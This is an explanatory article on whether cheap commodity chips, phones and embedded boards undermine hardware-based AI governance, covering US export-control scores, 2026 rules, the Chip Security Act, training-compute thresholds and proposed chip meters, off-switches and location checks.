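# Whether cheap commodity sensors and chips undermine hardware-based AI governance

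## What hardware-based AI governance is and why cheap chips challenge it

Hardware-based AI governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips that run it. Governments decide who may buy certain processors, where those processors may go and what their owners may do with them. Some proposals would also build enforcement into the chip, using a meter that counts its work, a check on its location or a licence that expires. The approach depends on the most capable AI systems needing very large numbers of very expensive chips that only a handful of companies can make. But many useful AI systems run on gaming cards, phones, laptops and small circuit boards, often with a cheap camera attached, and almost none of the proposed rules cover such hardware.

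### Training, inference and open weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers pass large amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the trained network, for example to answer a question or find a face in a picture. Both require compute, meaning processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Engineers measure how much processing is done by counting arithmetic operations.

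Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Training a model takes far more computation than generating one answer, and running a single copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) might take only a few dozen chips. Inference, or running trained models, still accounts for most of the AI compute in use because so many people ask for answers.

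A developer can also publish a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download this open-weight model and run it without permission, and the developer cannot take it back. Sastry and colleagues, who compare AI chips with uranium, concede that the comparison does not hold for published weights. A country that obtains a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, which is slow and visible, but a person who downloads a model's weights can skip the equivalent step, training.

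### Why compute looks governable

The case for governing AI through chips starts with chips being physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are information that people can easily copy. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute make it feasible to govern.

- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building that needs permits and a large power supply.
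- Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing power at the same time.
- Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and read off their speed, memory and bandwidth.
- Supply is concentrated. One manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and some earlier steps in production also depend on a single company.

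*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that compute governance deserves attention because it is feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more cautious about the supply chain, treating its concentration as temporary because Chinese investment in chipmaking could end it.

Probably less than half of this carries over to a phone. An inspector could in principle count phone chips, and the advanced ones are made in the same few factories as the H100. But no satellite can detect a phone running a model, and nobody can practically withhold a product that shops sell to everyone. Detectability is a property of large installations, and excludability is a property of goods with few buyers.

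Proponents know this, and the first safeguard Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI chips. They object in principle to monitoring ordinary computers because it would expose private life, burden a digital economy that grew up without permits, and give a great deal of power to whoever did the monitoring. The exclusion was also practical because the line was easy to draw. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also estimated that renting enough cloud compute for a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, would cost at least $100 million, so no hobbyist would reach it by accident. (The prices in their footnote give about $520 million; the lower figure fits a run the size of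 GPT-4's.)

Several of these authors worked at OpenAI or had ties to it, and GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper, calls it healthy to suspect a bias toward AI developers. That suspicion has little basis in the case of consumer hardware, because rules that reached home computers would mostly hurt the big laboratories' open-weight competitors, and the paper argues against such rules.

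Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, under this exclusion, people will be able to do more and more, including risky things, on what the paper calls "ungovernable" compute. They recommend using governable compute early to build defences before the risky capabilities spread. The existence of capable gaming cards therefore does not refute their case for compute governance, which never depended on controlling such hardware. The harder question is how many of the goals people have for hardware governance do depend on controlling it.

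### Four aims

Writers on the subject tend to run together purposes that make very different demands on the hardware.

1. Oversight of the largest training runs. Governments want to know who is building the most capable models, and to attach duties such as safety tests. The people to be watched are a few companies with tens of thousands of chips each.
2. Denying rivals computing power at scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Here the total matters, and a few thousand smuggled chips do not defeat the purpose.
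3. Preventing misuse by individuals and small groups. The unit is one person with one model. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and a single graphics processor.
4. Keeping AI out of weapons and surveillance devices. The chip sits inside a drone or a camera, the model does one narrow task, and the user may be an army as easily as a militia.

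Oversight and denial concern quantities of compute that only a data centre can hold. Misuse by small groups and the arming of devices can happen on one chip, and Sastry and colleagues say that small-scale uses such as specialised military AI probably need other remedies. The main aim of the US export controls was to slow rivals' military progress, but they work by limiting data-centre chips. They can keep large clusters out of a rival's hands without restricting the processor in its drones.

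### The challenge as an argument

The case against hardware governance can then be set out in steps, each of which answers to a different kind of evidence.

1. Capable models shrink. Each year developers reach a given level of performance with less computation and smaller models. Measurements of models on ordinary machines test this claim, and simulations test how much harm a small model could do.
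2. The smaller models run on commodity chips, which manufacturers sell openly and by the hundred million. Benchmarks on phones and gaming cards test whether the models run well enough to matter. Market data test whether the chips are as cheap and common as the argument needs.
3. Those chips carry no governance features: no meter, no location check, no licence. Legal texts settle whether anyone requires such features, and engineering studies whether anyone could add them. Past controls on consumer electronics are the best guide to whether a requirement would stick.
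4. Therefore control of the chip no longer gives control of the capability. Parts recovered from weapons, and smuggling cases, test this conclusion directly, since they record what people actually used and what they still went to the trouble of smuggling.

Step 1 has good support, even from proponents of hardware-based governance. Sastry and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware make any fixed level of performance harder to govern each year, and that some capabilities never took much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, needed fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

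Step 3 is slightly too strong. Many phone chips already contain a walled-off area that protects secrets such as payment keys, and a regulator might try to build on it. Ansari, who rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms, mentions this possibility only in passing, as a potential way to monitor inference on edge devices (devices that run AI locally instead of in a data centre). He also cites tests that keep finding flaws in TrustZone, a widely used version from the British chip designer Arm.

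The main problem with the argument is that "the capability" in its conclusion is ambiguous. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a particular level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach, from the frontier, which gets more expensive. If a government worries about whatever the most capable model of the day can do, steps 1 to 3 can all be true and the conclusion still false, because that model will not fit on a phone. If it worries about a fixed ability, such as recognising a vehicle from the air, chips stop being a useful point of control once that ability fits on a cheap board. Oversight of large training runs and denial of compute to rivals depend mostly on the frontier, while the other two aims depend mostly on fixed abilities.

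The number of chips needed also limits the argument. A laptop serves one user, but a service with millions of users still needs thousands of AI chips. A hundred million phones cannot do the work of a supercomputer unless someone can make them train a model together. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged such massively decentralised training infeasible, but warned that nothing fundamental ruled it out. In 2026 Ansari reported that startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it remained unclear how close to the frontier such methods could get.

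A camera adds no computing power, but it lets a modest amount of computing power act on the physical world. A person has to act on the text that a language model on a laptop produces, whereas a small vision model attached to a camera can locate an object many times a second and a motor can follow it directly. Some cameras now have an AI processor built into the image sensor, so a customs officer looking for AI chips might see only a camera. This matters for weapons and surveillance devices, and to some degree for misuse by small groups, but it makes almost no difference to who can train a frontier model.

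### An early version of the worry

In 2022 the threat seemed to come instead from training AI on ordinary processors. Kirchner (2022) observed in *Compute governance*, a LessWrong post, that proposals for governing compute all assumed that advanced AI needs specialised chips. The assumption was reasonable, since estimates put such chips at up to a thousand times the efficiency of ordinary central processors (CPUs), a lead equal to some 20 years of normal progress in chipmaking. But that lead would matter less if much of the arithmetic these chips do so quickly were unnecessary.

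Kirchner had in mind a result from *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019), which trained large networks for recommendation tasks in one hour on a 44-core CPU. The same training took three and a half hours with the standard software, TensorFlow, on a V100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

SLIDE saves computation by skipping most of the network. For any one input, only a few of the units in a layer (its "neurons") respond strongly, yet ordinary training computes all of them. SLIDE stores the neurons in hash tables, where neurons with similar weights tend to land in the same bucket. It then hashes the input the same way and computes only the neurons in the matching buckets. If a neuron's hash code matches the input's with probability *p*, SLIDE retrieves that neuron with probability 1 − (1 − *p*^K)^L, where K is the number of codes joined together for each table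 and L is the number of tables. With K = 5 and L = 10, a neuron with *p* = 0.9 is almost certain to be retrieved, and one with *p* = 0.3 is retrieved about 2% of the time. A weight needs updating only if the neurons at both ends are active, so when 1% of the neurons in each layer are active, only one weight in 10,000 needs updating. These irregular memory lookups suit a CPU better than a GPU, which works best when multiplying full tables of numbers.

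Kirchner wrote that if the result held generally, existing supercomputers built from ordinary processors could be used for AI, Intel would matter to regulators as much as Nvidia, and anyone shut out of the market for AI chips could buy used CPUs. Kirchner then argued that it probably would not hold. The method works only where few neurons respond to each input, which is true of only some network designs, and the right hash function depends on the data. Nobody had shown that the method would scale to models with a trillion parameters, and the 44-core machine cost at least as much as the GPU. Three years after publication few people had adopted the method, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had become dominant in about the same time.

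*Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) made the program two to seven times faster on the same Intel hardware, and *Distributed SLIDE* (2022) spread it over clusters of simple CPUs with slow connections. In independent experiments in *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2023), however, SLIDE performed worse than ordinary full training on two large datasets, one of them a benchmark from the original work. The likely cause was that each example had only three to five correct labels, so early in training the method rarely picked the relevant neurons. A larger network might have done better, but the experiments kept the small one from the original paper. *Towards Memory-Efficient Training for Extremely Large Output Spaces* (2023) used a sparse final layer to train a classifier with 500,000 labels on a single commodity GPU.

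Members of the SLIDE team also founded a company, ThirdAI, to sell CPU training. *How ThirdAI uses Ray for Parallel Training of Billion-Parameter Neural Networks* (Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues, 2023) described how the company split training across many rented machines. A month later, ThirdAI (2023) announced a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, which it said was the first trained from scratch on CPUs alone. It compared the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The largest training runs stayed on data-centre chips, as Kirchner had expected.

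Ordinary processors have gained ground in inference, which means running a trained model. *Challenging GPU Dominance* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a language model with one billion parameters produced 17 tokens (word fragments) per second on an iPhone 15 Pro's CPU, against 12.8 on its GPU. *Mindbeam touts dramatic performance improvements in CPU-based AI inference* (Gillin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the startup Mindbeam was advertising large speed-ups for inference on CPUs, though that is a seller's claim. This route needs no breakthrough in training, because a well-funded developer can train the model on data-centre chips, within whatever rules apply, and publish the weights for a phone to run.

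## Which chips the laws and proposed rules cover

Most current law on AI chips is US export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, and exporters need a licence to send listed items to certain countries. AI chips are in category 3A090, and the boards, servers and computers that contain them are in 4A090. These rules govern movement across borders, so a buyer inside the United States can own any listed chip and run any model on it.

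### How the score works

BIS sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The official definition counts each multiply-accumulate step (a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in a neural network) as two operations. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so a score based on speed alone would depend on which number format the maker quoted. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of that effect. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and either figure gives a score of roughly 15,800.

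Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists speeds twice as high as those BIS counts. The listed speeds are for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, known as sparsity. BIS excludes this gain, so anyone working from the data sheet has to halve the figure.

A chip with a score of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090 regardless of its size. Below that, BIS applies a density test, which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. The agency added this test in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise wire together many smaller chips that each stayed under the limit. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 is in the strictest group, 3A090.a, along with the H100. Chips with intermediate scores and densities go into a second group, 3A090.b. A chip that scores under 1,600 is outside both groups.

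The exemption for chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres matters more for commodity hardware than the test does. Such a chip stays out of 3A090 unless it scores 4,800 or more. If it does, the 2023 rules created an exception that let the exporter notify BIS before shipping to China and ship without a full licence if the agency did not object.

The table applies these rules to six products, using the makers' published speeds without sparsity.

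| Product | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Density | Status under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, data-centre chip | 990 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 19 | Controlled |
| Nvidia L4, small data-centre card | 121 (16-bit) | 1,900 | 6.6 | Controlled |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, top gaming card of 2022 | 330 (16-bit) | 5,300 | 8.7 | Controlled, with the exception for chips not sold for data centres |
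| Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti, mid-range gaming card | 160 (16-bit) | 2,600 | 8.7 | Free |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 288V, laptop chip | 120 (8-bit) | 960 | Not needed | Free |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, embedded board | 138 (8-bit) | 1,100 | Not needed | Free |

"Free" here means free of the AI-chip controls. Sanctions on Russia, for instance, reach far more ordinary electronics.

Some consumer hardware is controlled. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card sold to the public, and PC Gamer notes that it has counted as a 3A090 and 4A090 product since 2023. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, which has part of the chip switched off and scores about 4,700.

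Nvidia builds the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti around the same chip design, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, scores higher on speed and density. Only the L4 is controlled, because Nvidia sells it for servers. Exempting the gaming card is defensible if the worry is large clusters, since gaming cards are awkward to pack into server racks, but the exemption does not depend on how much one card can compute.

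The rules clearly do not cover the Jetson, a type of board that investigators have found in drones. Nvidia advertises 275 trillion operations a second for it, and even that figure, which includes gains from sparsity, would give a score of only 2,200. At that score, the board would still be exempt because Nvidia markets it for robots and other devices.

TPP also leaves out memory, which often decides whether a machine can run a model. An Apple laptop with an M4 Max chip can have 128 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use, compared with 24 on the RTX 4090. The laptop can therefore hold a model about five times as large, though it will run the model slowly. Its TPP is well under 1,600. TPP is a reasonable measure of how much a chip adds to a training cluster, but a poor measure of which models a single user can run at home.

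### What changed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two major rules during the year, one loosening controls and the other tightening them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, relaxed licensing for some powerful chips bound for China and Macau. BIS had presumed that it would refuse these licences. It now considers them case by case if the chip scores under 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same score as the H100, qualifies for case-by-case review.

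The exporter must meet several conditions. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples, and the buyer must screen remote users. Re-exports from third countries still face presumed refusal. A chip can therefore score more than three times the control threshold and still go to China lawfully, so its category determines whether the exporter needs a licence but is a poor guide to whether one will be granted.

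The second rule closed a gap around rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company barred from buying certain chips could therefore use them remotely in a Malaysian data centre. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS presented the change as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

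Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total of 12 million TPP across linked data centres, or about 760 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers.

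The rule's licence requirements apply to items in 3A090 and 4A090, so a data centre of any size built from uncontrolled chips would not need a licence, though it would be expensive and awkward to build.

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Commerce Department had declined to enforce the scheme since May 2025, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The removed provisions included 4E091, an export category for model weights. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it never applied to open-weight models.

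Export controls come closest to covering ordinary chips at the manufacturing stage. A separate rule requires foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. The 2025 version lifted the presumption for chips that had fewer than 30 billion transistors, as most phone processors do, and met certain other conditions. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese firm that has a laptop or drone processor made abroad may therefore have to prove that the processor is not a data-centre chip, while anyone can buy a finished Jetson.

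### The Chip Security Act

An export licence determines who may receive a chip but does not track where the chip goes next. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported chips have reached forbidden countries. Its 2025 text covered products in 3A090 and 4A090, plus two subcategories (3A001.z and 4A003.z) for items listed elsewhere that also meet the AI-chip criteria. The RTX 4090 falls within that scope, as PC Gamer noted, but the laptop chip and the Jetson do not.

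The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the mandatory geotracking that many accounts describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which ranges from hardware and software features to periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as facility inspections, written assurances from companies, and "ping" checks, which roughly locate a chip by how long a signal takes to reach it. A chip owner could in principle satisfy the Act without any change to the chip.

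Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, objects that periodic inspections need not be surprise inspections. An operator could move evidence before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. The objection seems right, and it matters most if the department relies on audits alone.

The deadlines also grew longer between the two versions.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
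|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms on chips | The department "shall" require them | It "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

If Congress enacted the March text this month, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until about the end of 2030. Rehman blames industry pressure for the delay, though that is an assumption.

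The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law opposes built-in location checks, arguing that they would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit in chips that American and allied systems depend on. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and a cosponsor of the Act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of the industry's view in November. Newsroom America's report of the interview quotes him as saying that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". However, Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to MIT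 Technology Review's questions.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so this alone is weak evidence, but Nvidia's public conduct supports the same conclusion. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia went further on 30 November and made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of each chip, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Reuters had reported before the bill's introduction that Google tracks the location of chips across its own data centres.

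This experience makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in data centres. The trade associations' narrower complaint is stronger: nobody has validated the checks at the scale of global deployment. Smugglers are also less cooperative than cloud firms that want to keep buying from Nvidia. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that the earlier draft did not specify what would happen if users faked the signals. The March 2026 text at least requires a report when there is evidence of faking. None of this experience comes from gaming cards in private homes, where no fleet manager is watching and the owner may unplug the network cable.

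Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* relays an NBC News report that six companies specialising in tracking shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill in a letter. They would presumably gain customers if it became law.

The CAIS Action Fund also stresses that the 2025 text did not require any mechanism that impairs a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to show it before connecting. The bill would cover the same advanced chips, so it would tighten control of them without extending it to cheaper ones.

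The Act's passage now depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three export-control measures aimed at China to that bill, and Beijing denounced the effort (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November negotiators were considering three chip bills for the Senate's version, including the Chip Security Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, without naming them. The Act was not law as of that date.

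Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) describes a separate bill, which a House committee approved in January. The bill would let Congress review AI chip exports as it reviews arms sales, and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

### Thresholds on training

Other rules apply to models based on the computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.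 California also used the 10^26 threshold in a law on frontier models later that year.

An RTX 4090 working at its full rated speed on 16-bit numbers would need about 960 years to perform 10^25 operations. About 1,300 H100s could do it in 90 days at full speed, but in practice a developer would need several times as many, because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

Neither threshold counts inference for users. The European total does include computation used to improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Serving a model to a hundred million people or running downloaded weights on a laptop adds nothing to either total. Small models can fall below even a threshold written for a specific danger. AlphaFold 2, for example, would have been below the American order's biological threshold.

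The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that these thresholds would fail to reduce risk because the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, training Falcon took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as many. Hooker also points out that developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or use tools, and a count of training operations misses most of that gain. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with an index of other risk factors.

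Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and proposes using it only as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it costs almost nothing to measure. Under the European law, the Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate, on other grounds such as the number of business users, a model that falls below the threshold.

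Raising the threshold as the frontier advances works for oversight of the largest training runs, because it will still cover them. To cover models with a fixed dangerous ability, the threshold would have to fall instead, and each reduction would bring in more developers, most of them building nothing dangerous. Simulations of small models bear on whether that wider coverage is justified. Designating individual models avoids this problem only while a provider still controls the weights.

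The AI Act regulates some uses of AI regardless of compute. It bars police, with exceptions, from using real-time facial recognition in public, whether the recognition runs on a server or on a processor in the camera. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so neither it nor 3A090 covers the processor in a military drone.

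## Engineering studies of usage meters, location checks and chip licences

Current rules bind the people who sell, rent or use chips, and none requires the chips themselves to enforce anything. Several research groups have worked out how usage meters, location checks and chip licences could move part of the enforcement into the hardware. Their designs mostly assume a chip like the H100, which is expensive, nearly always online and owned by a company that regulators can locate. A gaming card, a phone or a circuit board inside a drone lacks some or all of those features.

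All the designs depend on digital signatures. A chip maker puts a secret number, the private key, into each chip and keeps the matching public key. When the chip signs a message with its private key, anyone who has the public key can confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. A chip's signed statement about its identity or the software it runs is called an attestation.

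The H100 can already produce attestations. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip during manufacture, and the chip checks at startup that Nvidia has signed its firmware (low-level control software), according to a RAND design study that Ansari summarises. Nvidia built these features to reassure customers who rent time on shared machines. They suit that purpose, but a regulator would have to guard against cheating by the chip's owner, who has physical access to it.

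### Usage meters

The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. The RAND study suggests adapting these counters and adding circuitry so that a licence could cap them. This is the cheapest route because the counters already exist. But engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed meters against an owner who wants to cheat.

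*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of operations. When the budget runs out, the chip slows down sharply or stops until a national regulator or treaty body renews it. Because the budget applies to each chip separately, developers can do more computation by using more chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches 10^25 operations, the European threshold, when each chip has done 10^21, which takes about 12 days at full speed. With 100,000 chips it takes 28 hours. A budget small enough to stop the larger cluster from reaching the threshold would also cut off a university running a single chip for more than about a day.

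*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), known as FlexHEG, proposes that meters on different chips exchange counts. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor, which monitors the instructions and data passing in and out and keeps the count. It signs its messages and encrypts them so that only the intended recipient can read them. Guarantee processors in many enclosures can combine their counts into a single statement, for example that training a given model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

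*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires the guarantee processor to be fast enough to run the checks and secure enough to withstand an attacker who gets through the enclosure. Outsiders also need a way to check that nobody hid a back door in its design or manufacture. Ansari points out that everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, and that nobody has published an estimate of the resulting slowdown. The FlexHEG designers are confident that some version can work, but they expect strong physical security to take several years and early versions to provide less of it.

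James Petrie, one of those designers, has also proposed spreading the security across the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip cannot work without. Each block generates a random number, which an outside authority signs. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired in, then adds to its usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of circuitry and the chip's calculations go wrong. Because the number is random, an old signature can't be reused.

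Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add the protections that smartcard and payment-terminal makers have found necessary. Blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5% of the chip, so space is probably not the obstacle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* identifies more serious ones. Thousands of extra blocks would complicate the chip's layout, a faulty block could shut out a legitimate customer, and other countries would trust the system only after closely inspecting the design, the factory and the handling of the keys.

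### Location checks

A location check times a signal. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it. The server confirms the signature and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 km.

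A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the reply travel faster than light, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. If a buyer states that a chip is in Singapore, a signed reply to a server there within 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. The chip would have to answer a local server in under 1.5 milliseconds, which ordinary internet connections do not always achieve. Deliberately slowing the replies enlarges the area in which the chip might be, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests treating a suspiciously large area as a warning sign.

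*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares timed pings with GPS and with positioning by mobile masts and wifi routers. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but an attacker can fake it with about $200 of equipment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Masts and routers give a position accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in cities, but attackers can manipulate them. Pings place a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but that is often enough for export control, where the question is usually which country the chip is in.

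IAPS concluded that chip designers could add ping checks through software alone, and that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It did not claim that the checks would stop everyone. A technically advanced adversary with private fibre lines could beat location estimates that assume normal internet delays, but not the limit set by the speed of light.

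Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which chips monitor one another. Servers sold together exchange regular messages and detect when one disappears from the group, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. The method can confirm that the servers are still together, but not where they are.

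The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security.

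The team compared inspections with pings by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, so the ranking seems robust to the assumptions the team varied. The simulations are weaker evidence on whether pings are worth their cost, because that depends on how many chips smugglers divert and how much smuggling the checks would deter. Feldgoise called the deterrent effect unknowable, and estimates of total smuggling rely heavily on the cases investigators happen to have found.

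CSET concludes that location checks would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that they also have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is that a chip that never replies to a ping gives no location, so the system can show that it is missing but not that it is in Shenzhen. Somebody still has to go and look, which is why CSET pairs pings with inspections.

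CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, then having BIS settle on one or more after a trial period. It also recommends that a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed owners several times. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

Tech Policy Press published a critique in May 2025 arguing that a processor's location means little without context. A processor in Singapore might serve a US company's regional customers or belong to an intermediary with ties to China. The critique is fair, and BIS's November rule on remote access exists because location alone was not enough. But the critique is a reason to add customer checks to location checks rather than to abandon them.

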